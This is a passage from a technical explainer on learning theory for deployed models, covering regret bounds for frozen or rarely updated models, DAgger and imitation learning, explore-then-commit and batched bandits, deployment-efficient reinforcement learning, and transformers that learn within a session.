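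With a perfect simulator and enough simulated sequences, the regret for a class of VC dimension d is on the order of d log T. For thresholds over a million rounds, this is about 20, ignoring constants. If the simulator is imperfect, the regret can be much larger. Even with a thousand simulated sequences per round, Voitovych and colleagues' bound includes a term of about T/10 times the relative entropy between the real process and the simulated one. A simulator that can continue any given history, as a language model continues a text, reduces the regret to the order of √(dT(1 + relative entropy)). Such a simulator also allows learning when no rule in the class is always right, which is otherwise impossible even for some classes of VC dimension 1.

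A single algorithm provably has sublinear regret on every process that a computer can generate in a given polynomial amount of time, so the process need not be identified in advance. The correct label must still be the output of one of the class's rules on the input. None of these results covers a frozen model, because the learner sees the correct label after every prediction and keeps learning from these labels.

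In *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, Foster, Han and colleagues (2024) study whether a developer could build an online learner out of ordinary training runs. Their learner sees all past inputs but not the outcomes. In each round it receives a newly trained model whose total error on the past inputs is at most β, and it has to predict well on the next input, which may be unlike any before. For a finite class of N candidate models, they construct a method whose total error is on the order of (β + 1) ln N, and they show that no method can do substantially better in general.

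The method has to use the earlier models as well as the newest, because Foster and colleagues prove that no method using only the newest can guarantee a low total error. In the Halving example, following one surviving hypothesis instead of the majority vote had the same weakness. A company that retrains on all its data and serves only the latest model is in a similar position, so fitting the past well does not by itself give it an online guarantee.

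Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can do this conversion in general. For yes-or-no questions with infinitely many candidate rules, the conversion is possible only if the Littlestone dimension is finite, so it doesn't work for thresholds.

### DAgger: learning online before freezing

A model's own actions can also change its inputs. When a self-driving car steers slightly wrong, its next camera image is taken from a position that a good driver would not have been in. Similarly, each word a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next.

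The simplest way to train such a policy is to record an expert and copy what the expert does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can work badly. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 0.1% of the situations an expert driver meets, and a trip has 1,000 steps. If the car recovers at once from each mistake, about one step per trip goes wrong. But a mistake may take the car off the road, where the expert never drove and the policy has learned nothing. If every later step then goes wrong too, the expected number of bad steps is about 368. In general, a policy with error rate ε can take up to H²ε more bad steps than the expert, on average, over a trip of H steps.

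Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy make its mistakes during training:

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
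4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer freezes the policy that does best in validation.

In the regret analysis, each repetition is a round. A policy's loss in that round is how often it disagrees with the expert in the situations that the current policy leads to. Those situations change whenever the current policy changes, so they are not independent draws from one distribution. Ordinary online-to-batch conversion therefore does not apply, but a regret bound for adversarial data still holds.

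Training on all the data so far is follow the leader, which has low regret if the losses curve upwards enough, as squared error does. The average disagreement of the successive policies, each measured in the situations it causes, is then at most the regret per round plus the average disagreement of the best fixed policy on all the collected situations. At least one of the successive policies is no worse than their average, so this bound holds for that policy in the situations it will cause after freezing.

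Suppose a single wrong action adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. A frozen policy with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself then has a total loss at most uHε above the expert's. In the driving example with u = 5, the bound on this extra loss is 5 instead of 1,000. If mistakes can't be repaired, u can be as large as H and the advantage disappears.

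Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert. Plain copying did not improve with more data, because most laps looked alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the copying policy often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert labeled those situations and the policies learned to get out. In handwriting recognition, where earlier predictions affect only a small part of the input, DAgger raised accuracy by less, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters.

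The guarantee requires an expert who can label unfamiliar situations, and some policy in the class that can imitate the expert well across all of them. The frozen policy must also be used in the same environment it was trained in. DAgger corrects for the distribution shift that the policy itself causes, but the guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes, for example because other drivers start to behave differently.

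### Later results on copying experts

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that copying is often better than the H²ε bound suggests. They consider policies that use the same parameters at every step and train them with the logarithmic loss, which is higher when a policy assigns a lower probability to the expert's action. They assume that the class of policies contains the expert's policy.

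When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a simple calculation shows why copying works. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in 1% of trips. The probability that it matches the expert throughout 1,000 recorded trips is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. With 1,000 such candidates, the probability that at least one matches every recorded trip is at most about 4%. The length of the trips doesn't affect this calculation, because each trip counts as one example. The reward lost by copying therefore grows only in proportion to H, or not at all if the total reward per trip has a fixed limit. Foster and colleagues proved that online imitation cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the copied policies worse.

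That result is not conclusive when no available policy matches the expert. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the remaining error misspecification error, and neither more computation nor a better algorithm can remove it. A small language model that imitates a much larger one may well be unable to match it. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that interaction with the expert helps in such cases. An interactive learner only has to represent the expert's value function, which predicts how well things will go from each situation and can be simpler than the expert's policy. Their method had its largest advantage when the learner's network was much less expressive than the expert's.

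Interaction also helps when the expert makes random errors. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that a fixed share of the expert's actions is noise and that the learner wants to match the expert without the noise. If 20% of actions are noise, only about one 31-step demonstration in 1,000 is free of it. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed for copying grows exponentially with the number of steps, while a learner that queries the noisy expert in situations the learner itself reaches needs a number that grows only polynomially.

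The interactive method they analyse is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model evaluates each step. They tested it on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% noise, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher whose answers were made very random. Their version clearly outperformed copying in both tests and remained competitive when the teacher was reliable.

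## Exploring before release and updating only rarely

DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in every situation. Without one, a developer has to try different options and compare the results. The developer can do this before release and then freeze the option that did best, or keep trying options across releases, freezing each version until the next. Bandit theory covers both approaches, and in both, how much freezing worsens results depends mostly on whether the world stays the same.

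### Simple regret

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, study a learner for which only the final choice counts:

1. In each of n rounds, the learner tries one of K options and sees its loss.
2. After the last round, the learner recommends one option.
3. Its simple regret is the expected loss of the recommended option minus the expected loss of the best one.

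Losses during the n rounds don't matter. Bubeck and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every patient given the worse treatment suffers, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company that tests several formulas for a skin cream only needs the one it sells to be good. Testing an AI model before release is more like testing the cream, because a bad answer in a test usually harms nobody.

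An algorithm with low cumulative regret also produces a reasonable final choice. If it recommends each option with a probability equal to the share of rounds it spent on that option, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, n. Online-to-batch conversion uses the same method when it picks a version at random. The cumulative regret of UCB1 grows like ln n, so its simple regret falls at least as fast as (ln n)/n, up to a constant. The simple regret of a learner that tries every option equally often falls exponentially with n, which is far better in the long run.

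### Why low regret in use can lead to a worse final choice

The main theorem of Bubeck and colleagues shows that this difference is unavoidable. Suppose that an algorithm's expected cumulative regret after n rounds is at most a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the success rates of the options. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 100%. For some ordering of these options,

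simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the second best, and D is a constant that depends on the options. The lower the guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher this minimum. The theorem mentions the ordering because an algorithm that always picks the first option on the list has no regret at all if that option happens to be the best.

The proof uses the case where the best option fails every time it is tried. Suppose there are three options and the best one succeeds 60% of the time. After early failures, a low-regret algorithm mostly tries the other two, so the best one may get only about ln n of the n trials. For n = 300 that is about 6 trials, and the chance that all 6 fail is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. If they do, the algorithm has no evidence that this option is any good and will probably recommend another. If the learner instead tries all three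 options equally often, the best one gets 100 trials, and the chance that they all fail is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

In general, if an algorithm makes about ln n trials of options that look worse, the chance of such a run is a power of 1/n. No rule for choosing the final recommendation can make up for the missing trials. So if a developer explores with an algorithm designed for low regret in use and then freezes the result, they may have too little data on the rejected options to be sure of the choice.

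But the theorem is about large n. With 1,000 options and 2,000 trials, equal exploration tries each option only twice, while an algorithm like UCB1 can spend the second thousand trials on options that did well in the first thousand. Bubeck and colleagues found, in theory and in simulations, that such algorithms can make a better final choice than equal exploration when n is small or moderate.

### How much to explore before freezing

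Suppose a developer has two candidate models, one of which makes 10 more errors per hundred requests than the other, so that Δ = 0.1. The developer tests each on n = 1,000 independent requests and freezes the one with fewer errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of freezing the worse model is at most

exp(−nΔ²) = exp(−10),

or about 1 in 22,000. The simple regret is at most 0.1 times this, or 0.0000045 errors per request.

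That is tiny, but it does not shrink after release, so the bound on the expected number of extra errors grows in proportion to use, from 4.5 over a million requests to 4,540 over a billion. This expected number averages two very different outcomes. The developer almost certainly froze the better model, which makes no extra errors. If the developer froze the worse one, it makes 100 million extra errors over a billion requests, while a live learner would have detected the mistake early.

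A developer who knows how many requests T the model will serve can choose n accordingly. If errors in testing count as much as errors in use, the expected total is at most

nΔ + TΔ × exp(−nΔ²).

The first term is the cost of testing the worse model, and the second is the expected cost of freezing it. Their sum is smallest at n = ln(TΔ²)/Δ²:

| Requests after release | Bound on extra errors after 1,000 tests of each | Best number of tests of each | Bound on the total with that number |
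|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.5 | 921 | 102 |
| 1 billion | 4,540 | 1,612 | 171 |
| 1 trillion | 4.5 million | 2,303 | 240 |

Each tenfold increase in use requires only about 230 more tests of each model. A frozen choice can therefore have regret that grows only logarithmically with use, if the developer tests for long enough and the requests keep coming from the same distribution.

The calculation also requires the developer to know the gap. If the true gap is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the 1,612 tests recommended for a billion requests are too few. The bound on the chance of a wrong choice is then 52%, which doesn't guarantee better odds than choosing at random, and a wrong choice causes 20 million extra errors. To protect against every possible gap, the developer would need on the order of T^(2/3) tests, about a million for a billion requests, and the worst-case regret would be of the same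 order.

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out the exact long-run price of committing. Their example is a company that shows visitors two website layouts at random and then uses the more profitable one for the rest of the month. They assume two options with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and a known T. For large T, the lowest achievable regret is (ln T)/Δ times the following constants:

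| | Fixed number of trials, then commit | Stop when the evidence suffices, then commit | Never commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | no logarithmic regret possible | 4 | 2 |

A flexible stopping time helps because some experiments give a clear result early. If the company knows the gap Δ, it can compare the two averages after each pair of trials and stop once they differ by at least ln(TΔ²)/(nΔ), where n is the number of trials of each option so far. This reduces the regret to a quarter of what it would be with a fixed stopping time.

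Committing doubles the regret even with the best stopping rule, because a company that has committed can't go back, as a live learner can, if the chosen option starts to disappoint after the trial. For a billion rounds and a gap of 0.1 that isn't known in advance, the leading terms of the regret are about 829 for committing and 414 for never committing. The difference matters little here, because even 829 is a negligible loss over a billion rounds.

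The result assumes that the company tries the two options equally often before it commits. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains why a condition like this is needed. Without one, a live learner that explores until the last round would also count as exploring and then committing. The factor of two also disappears if the company may revise its choice after committing. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) analyses a strategy with two phases of exploration and two of commitment. The strategy's long-run regret matches that of learners that never commit.

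### Retraining as batched learning

A developer who releases a new version every few months gets many chances to update the model. In the theory of batched bandits, the learner divides the T rounds into M batches and looks at the results only at the end of each. Its policy is frozen within a batch, so each batch corresponds to one released version. In clinical trials, doctors likewise treat a whole group of patients before they design the next trial. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), which was motivated by such trials, analysed the case of two options.

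Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to K options. Their algorithm gradually eliminates the bad ones:

1. During the first batch, the learner uses all options equally often.
2. At the end of the batch, it drops every option whose average is clearly worse than the best average.
3. It repeats this with the remaining options in longer and longer batches.
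4. In the last batch, it uses only the option with the best average.

If each option's distribution never changes, the worst-case regret is of the order of √K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 1 for a single version and approaches 1/2, the best that a live learner can do, as the number of versions grows. For a billion rounds, ignoring the factor √K as well:

| Number of versions | Order of regret | For a billion rounds |
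|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 1 billion |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 1 million |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 139,000 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 63,000 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 44,000 |
| New version every round | T^(1/2) | 32,000 |

The row for two versions covers exploring and then committing when the gap is unknown. Each further version roughly halves the exponent's distance from 1/2, so the number of versions needed to match a live learner grows only like log log T. For a billion rounds, log₂ log₂ T is about 4.9. Gao and colleagues also proved that substantially fewer versions are not enough, and that a learner gains almost nothing by choosing the update times as it goes instead of fixing them in advance.

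The timing of the updates matters, though. With five versions and a billion rounds, the updates come after about 44,000, 9.3 million, 135 million and 513 million rounds. The first batch must be short because the learner has no data yet and may lose up to 1 per round. After t rounds, the surviving options are within about 1/√t of the best one, so the learner loses at most about 44,000 over the next 44,000 × √t rounds. The maximum loss is therefore about the same for each batch, even though the last is more than 10,000 times as long as the first.

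These figures are for the worst case, in which the options are hard to tell apart. If one option is better than the rest by a clear gap, a live learner's regret grows only like ln T, and matching that takes more updates. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* that on the order of ln T updates are enough, where ln T is about 21 for a billion rounds. They use a similar elimination method with batches that grow by a constant factor.

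The developer doesn't have to know T in advance either. The method in *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) needs only about ln T updates and works without a fixed end date. It is a version of Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

These schemes assume bandit feedback, so each version in service except the last has to explore by trying every option still in contention. A company that serves one fixed answer to each request and retrains on the logs doesn't do this. To satisfy the theory, it would have to vary the answers on purpose, or have people rate alternatives that users never see.

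### Policy switches and deployments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an action affects the situations that follow, unlike a choice in a bandit problem, which affects only its own round. The learner may therefore need several updates just to reach all of those situations. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) review research on learning with few updates, which they describe as a middle ground between learning from a fixed dataset and updating after every episode. They note that in sensitive fields such as healthcare, each new policy needs extensive testing and approval.

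Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, count how often the learner switches policy. Each episode has H steps, with S possible situations (called states) and A possible actions at each step. Their algorithm works in stages, much like the elimination method for bandits. In each stage it runs up to HSA policies, each designed to reach one combination of step, state and action as often as possible. It then uses the data to estimate the value of every remaining policy and discards those that are clearly worse than the best.

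This requires on the order of HSA × log log T switches and keeps regret to the order of √T. Qiao and colleagues proved that no algorithm with regret of that order can use fewer switches, up to constant factors. Even an algorithm whose average regret tends to zero needs on the order of HSA switches. The log log T factor hardly matters in practice because, as Qiao and colleagues point out, it is only about 5 even when T is the number of atoms in the observable universe.

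With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, the factor HSA is 5,000. But these results are for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state and therefore explore little between switches. Far fewer versions are enough if each version may mix many policies at random. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that achieves near-optimal regret with on the order of H + log log T batches and fixes the whole schedule in advance. In the example, that is about 15 batches for a billion episodes, ignoring constants.

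Deployment complexity, like simple regret, is a measure for a developer who cares only about the final policy. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) define it in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* as the number of deployments an algorithm needs before it can return a policy within ε of the best. Each deployment collects the same number of episodes, which the developer must fix beforehand. That number can be large, but it may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, because otherwise the developer could try exponentially many policies at once and finish in a single deployment.

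For problems that are linear in d numerical features, Huang and colleagues proved that the number of deployments must be at least on the order of dH with deterministic policies and, up to a logarithmic factor, H with random ones. They explain this with the example of a medical treatment in several stages. If the treatment in an early stage doesn't work, patients drop out, and the doctors get too little data on the later stages. The doctors therefore have to find a good early treatment before they can learn about the next stage. Each deployment extends what they know by only a few stages, because the number of stages gained grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients.

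*Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) showed that H deployments also suffice if the learner can reach every part of the feature space. The data are then enough to find a good policy for any reward the developer chooses later.

Qiao and Wang also point out a problem with making all deployments equally long. To keep regret over the whole run to order √T, the first deployment can't be much longer than √T rounds, because its policy may be bad in every one of them. If the others are the same length, there must be at least about √T deployments, which is about 32,000 for a billion rounds. In the bandit case, about 5 are enough when the lengths can grow. Releasing at equal intervals is therefore a poor way to start from nothing. It does less harm if the developer already has a good model from training before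 the first release, since the early versions then lose much less than 1 per round.

### When the data are adversarial

The good results so far depend on an unchanging environment. The Hedge bound holds even when the environment changes, so the next question is how less frequent updates affect it.

Suppose there is full feedback, but the learner updates only once every b rounds. It can then treat each block of b rounds as a single round with a loss between 0 and b. There are T/b such rounds, so the regret is at most

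b × √((T/b) × ln N / 2) = √(bT ln N / 2).

This is √b times the bound for a learner that updates every round. With N = 1,000 options and a billion rounds:

| Rounds between updates | Number of blocks | Regret bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 59,000 | 0.00006 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1.9 million | 0.002 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 59 million | 0.06 |
| 100 million | 10 | 588 million | 0.59 |

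Updating every million rounds multiplies the bound by 1,000. Average regret still goes to zero if b stays fixed while T grows, but with only ten blocks the guarantee is nearly useless.

A better algorithm can't avoid this. In a proof by Esfandiari and colleagues, a coin flip decides which of two options is right throughout each batch. The learner can't update until the batch is over, so it is right half the time on average. The option that turns out to be right more often beats the learner by at least T/(2√(3B)) in expectation, where B is the number of batches. For a billion rounds and 1,000 equal batches this is 9.1 million, about half the Hedge bound of 18.6 million for two options. The proof was written for bandit feedback, but it also works with full feedback, because past coin flips don't help to predict the next one.

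With bandit feedback, K options and T rounds split into B batches fixed in advance, the best achievable regret is of the order of √(T × (K + T/B)), ignoring logarithms. T/B is the length of a batch. When batches are much longer than K rounds, nearly all of the regret comes from the delay, and the guarantee is hardly worse than it would be with full feedback.

Esfandiari and colleagues proved a further limit that applies even if the learner chooses the length of each batch as it goes. In their example, two options are equally bad until a random moment, when one of them becomes perfect and stays so. The learner can't find out until the next update, and in the meantime it loses a quarter of a batch's reward in expectation. Its regret over T rounds and B batches is therefore at least T/(4B). A live learner choosing among K options has regret of the order of √(KT). Matching that takes at least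 on the order of √(T/K) updates, or about 10,000 for a billion rounds and ten options. The world changes only once in this example, so rare updates can lead to high regret even when the data aren't very hostile.

A learner with full feedback can do better than one that updates at fixed times if it watches the losses in every round and chooses when to switch. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, allow it at most S switches between options. About √(T ln N) switches, or 83,000 in the example with 1,000 options, are enough for the usual regret. With fewer, regret is of the order of (T ln N)/S. For 1,000 switches that is about 7 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in T, compared with a bound of 59 million for 1,000 updates at fixed times. A company could imitate this by scoring several candidate models on every request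 and replacing the one in service when the scores change. With bandit feedback the advantage disappears, because regret then falls only as 1/√S.

If each switch carries a penalty, the theory also gives an idea of how many switches are worthwhile. With full feedback, the lowest achievable sum of regret and switching penalties is of the order of √(cT ln N), where c is the penalty per switch, T is the number of rounds and N is the number of options. Suppose testing and releasing a new version counts as much as 10,000 errors. For a billion rounds and 1,000 options, the sum is then about 8.3 million, so there can be at most about 830 switches. With bandit feedback, the sum grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) established this rate up to logarithmic factors, and *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) refines it to (T/log T)^(2/3).

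Altschuler and Talwar's bounds assume that the adversary fixes all losses in advance. If the learner can switch only a limited number of times, an adversary who reacts to the learner's choices can force regret proportional to T by making whichever option is in use fail until the learner replaces it. Attackers who find a prompt that defeats a released model's safeguards are in much the same position, because they can reuse it until the developer changes the model or blocks the prompt.

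### How often a model needs updating

For tasks that stay the same, such as arithmetic or translation between two established languages, the theory supports the current practice of a few releases a year. A handful of updates can achieve nearly as much as constant learning if the developer collects informative feedback between them.

For tasks that change, the interval between updates sets a minimum loss. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a year, spread evenly, and a change such as a new version of a popular programming library makes 1% of its answers wrong. If the developer releases a new model every three months, the change comes on average 125 million requests before the next release, and the model makes about 1.25 million errors. With an update every five hours, which the coding company Cursor has reached for one of its models, it would make about 2,900. Both figures assume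 the next update corrects the problem completely.

The worst-case guarantees differ just as much. With 1,000 options and full feedback, the Hedge bound for this service is 0.93 per request if it updates quarterly and 0.04 if it updates every five hours. No loss exceeds 1, so the quarterly bound guarantees almost nothing.

Frequent retraining alone doesn't guarantee even the weaker bound, because that bound applies to Hedge. A developer who always releases the candidate that has done best so far is using the follow-the-leader rule, whose regret can grow in proportion to T. To get the bound, the developer would have to divide the requests among several candidates in the proportions that Hedge prescribes.

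## Learning within a session while the weights stay fixed

If training has produced weights that work as a learning algorithm, a chat model's context can hold that algorithm's changing state, just as running totals hold the state of Hedge. The model could then have a regret bound over a session.

### A learning algorithm in fixed weights

*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an online learner as two fixed functions. One computes a prediction from the current state and input, and the other computes the next state from the current state, the input and the feedback.

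They then worked out by hand the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that does this for Weighted Majority. This is an older relative of Hedge, in which several experts answer a yes-or-no question and the learner combines their answers. Two layers are enough:

1. One vector in the context stores a number for each expert, which is the logarithm of that expert's weight.
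2. To predict, the network uses attention, an operation that averages parts of the input in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. If the scores are the logarithms of the experts' weights, the result is the weighted vote.
3. When the correct answer arrives, the network adds η to the number of every expert who was right, and the new vector becomes part of the next round's input.

Raising the weights of the experts who were right has the same effect on the proportions as lowering the others' weights. If the learner answers "yes" with a probability equal to the weighted share of "yes" votes, it is therefore running Hedge, with Hedge's regret bound. For four experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 26 more mistakes than the best expert makes. The construction is exact only if attention can focus entirely on one position, but Anand and colleagues proved that ordinary attention can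 approximate it as closely as desired over any fixed number of rounds.

Developers train language models instead of setting the weights by hand, however, so it matters what algorithm training produces.

### The bound for a Bayesian mixture

Developers usually measure a language model's prediction error by log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives a loss of 4.6.

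Suppose each training sequence comes from one of several sources, and the model can't tell at the start which one. The best possible predictor is then a Bayesian mixture. It gives each source i a prior weight w(i), equal to that source's share of the training data, and predicts with the weighted average of the sources' probabilities. After each outcome, it multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

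The regret bound for a mixture takes four steps:

1. Multiplying the mixture's probabilities over all T rounds gives the probability it assigned to the whole sequence.
2. That probability is w(1)P(1) + w(2)P(2) + …, where P(i) is the probability source i gives to the whole sequence.
3. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least w(i)P(i) for every source i.
4. Taking −ln of both sides gives

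total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of source i + ln(1/w(i)).

The proof assumes nothing about where the sequence came from. With ten equally common sources, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best source by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however long the session. For a source that made up a billionth of the training data, the limit is 20.7. The bound is a special case of the Hedge proof with η = 1. For log loss, the mix loss then equals the mixture's own loss, so only the term (ln N)/η remains.

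The comparison is only with sources in the mixture. Suppose the training data contain two kinds of coin, which land heads 80% and 20% of the time, and the deployed model predicts flips of a fair coin. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the mixture and each of its sources have a total log loss of 91.6, while a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 50% has a loss of 69.3. The mixture has zero regret against its own sources, but its loss will keep growing by about 0.22 more per flip than that predictor's.

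### What a trained network inherits

A trained network only approximates the mixture. Its regret against source i is at most ln(1/w(i)) plus the amount by which its total loss exceeds the mixture's on the same sequence. For the mixture's bound to apply to the network, the network must stay close to the mixture on the sequences it processes in use.

Training encourages this only on average over the training data. If a source supplies a millionth of the sequences, and the network's loss on each of them is 100 higher than the mixture's, the average training loss per sequence rises by only 0.0001. The developer would hardly notice that increase, but a user whose task resembles that source would notice the worse predictions. For sequences unlike any in training, the training loss doesn't limit how far the network's loss can exceed the mixture's.

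Anand and colleagues measured the excess in a case where they knew the ideal mixture. One of four experts, chosen secretly, determined the correct answers, and each answer had a fixed chance of being flipped. They trained a small transformer that carries a vector from round to round, as in their construction, but did not specify what the vector should store. After 500 rounds, the ideal mixture had a log-loss regret of 1.39, which is ln 4, and the trained network had 1.51, slightly above the mixture bound. Weighted Majority with a standard learning rate for that number of rounds had a regret of 8.52, so the network gained a lot from training on data like the test data.

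In another experiment, the four experts were right between 30% and 90% of the time. The training sequences had at most 200 rounds, but the network still performed well on sequences of 1,000 rounds. Its regret was −21, compared with −28 for the ideal Bayesian learner and 5 for Weighted Majority. Regret can be negative here because a learner that bets against an expert who is usually wrong can beat every expert. When the researchers let the network carry only one word from its vocabulary, instead of a vector, to the next round, its regret was 146. A probe of its internal state found no record of the experts' past errors, and the network's predictions amounted to a simple majority vote.

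### Training a network to make decisions

With bandit feedback, predicting well isn't enough, because the learner also has to explore. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analysed how a network can learn to do this from recorded decisions:

1. The developer draws many environments from one distribution, such as bandit problems that differ in which option is best.
2. In each environment, some algorithm makes T decisions, and the developer records its choices and rewards.
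3. An expert labels every round with an action.
4. The developer trains a transformer to predict the expert's action from the history up to that round.

The network learns to imitate the expert's average behaviour given that history. If the expert is a learning algorithm such as UCB1, the network learns to behave like that algorithm.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which the expert instead knows the environment and always names the best option. Suppose that when a certain history occurs, the best option is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. The expert then labels this history A 70% of the time, so the network learns to choose A with probability 0.7. This is Thompson sampling, which explores even though the expert never does.

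Lin, Bai and Mei proved regret bounds for such networks. One of them concerns linear bandits, in which the expected reward of an option is a weighted sum of d known features. If the network learns from records of LinUCB, a version of UCB1 for this problem, its expected regret is at most of the order of

d√T × ln T + T² × √(C/n).

The first term is the regret of LinUCB. The second is the extra regret from imperfect imitation, where n is the number of training sequences and C measures the variety of networks that training can choose from. The factor T² arises because a wrong choice changes the history that later choices depend on, as in the self-driving car example.

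The bound has several conditions:

- The network must be large enough to run the algorithm. Lin, Bai and Mei construct one for LinUCB with on the order of √T layers.
- Training must find the network that fits the records best.
- The environments in use must come from the same distribution as those in training. The bound is an average over that distribution, so regret in an unusual environment can be much higher.
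- If the recorded decisions come from a different algorithm than the one the network is meant to imitate, the second term grows by a factor that can be exponential in T.

The theorem also requires an enormous number of training sequences. In their analysis, C can grow like T^3.5, so the second term is guaranteed to fall to the order of √T only when n is on the order of T^6.5. For 200 rounds, that is about 10¹⁵ sequences, before accounting for the number of features and options. In their experiment, a small transformer trained on 100,000 sequences did about as well as LinUCB over 200 rounds with ten options. The theorem helps explain this result but does not guarantee it.

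The regret theorem does not cover conditions outside the training distribution, and results there vary. In early experiments, Lin, Bai and Mei found that their trained networks did poorly when the rewards were distributed differently or the runs were longer than in training, but Lee and colleagues reported that theirs generalised to new kinds of task.

A developer could also train a network directly to have low regret. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, studied a network with one attention layer, trained on random losses to minimize its squared regret. They proved that at one stationary point of this training, where the gradient is zero, the network computes Hedge exactly, with a learning rate on the order of 1/√T.

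A network at that point has a Hedge bound for every sequence of bounded losses, including sequences unlike those in training, because the bound is proved for the algorithm the network runs. The theorem does not show that training reaches this point, and it does not cover large language models, which have many layers and no simple formula for what they compute.

Training can also leave an error that no amount of context removes. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) studies a model that learns from demonstrations of good decisions in its context instead of from its own trials. For a simplified network with one attention layer, part of the error shrinks with more demonstrations, but another part depends only on how many examples each training sequence contained.

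For instance, with five features of equal variance and 100 examples per training sequence, the network's estimates of each action's value stay about 6% too close to zero. This does not change which action looks best. But if the variances differ, the wrong action can look best, and the network may then repeat the mistake in every round. In their experiments with full language models, fine-tuning on such demonstrations roughly halved the shortfall from the optimal policy on long tasks.

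### What clearing the context costs

Even a model that runs Hedge perfectly starts from scratch in each new session. With 10 options, 100 rounds per session and full feedback, its regret bound is √(100 × ln 10 / 2), or about 10.7 per session. Over a million sessions, the bounds total 10.7 million. A single learner that ran Hedge over all 100 million rounds without restarting would have a bound of about 10,700.

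| | Full feedback (Hedge) | Bandit feedback (EXP3) |
|---|---|---|
| One session of 100 rounds | 10.7 | 68 |
| A million sessions, context cleared after each | 10.7 million | 68 million |
| One learner that remembers all sessions | 10,700 | 68,000 |

Clearing the context multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of sessions, here 1,000. With bandit feedback, the single-session bound allows a regret of 0.68 per round, which is almost no guarantee.

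These are worst cases, and many sessions are easier. A model that mistranslates a term until a user corrects it makes one mistake per session. But over a million sessions it makes a million mistakes, while a learner that remembered the first correction would make one.

The two totals, however, use different comparators: the sum over sessions compares the model with the best option in each session, while the long-running learner's bound compares the learner with one option for all sessions. Suppose that for each user one of the ten options is always right and the others are wrong half the time, and that each option is the right one for a tenth of users. Any single option then makes 45 errors per session on average, and a learner that does no better can still have low regret. A version of Hedge that restarts for each user makes at most 10.7 errors per session. Clearing the context therefore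 adds many errors when users need the same option, but can do little harm when their needs differ.

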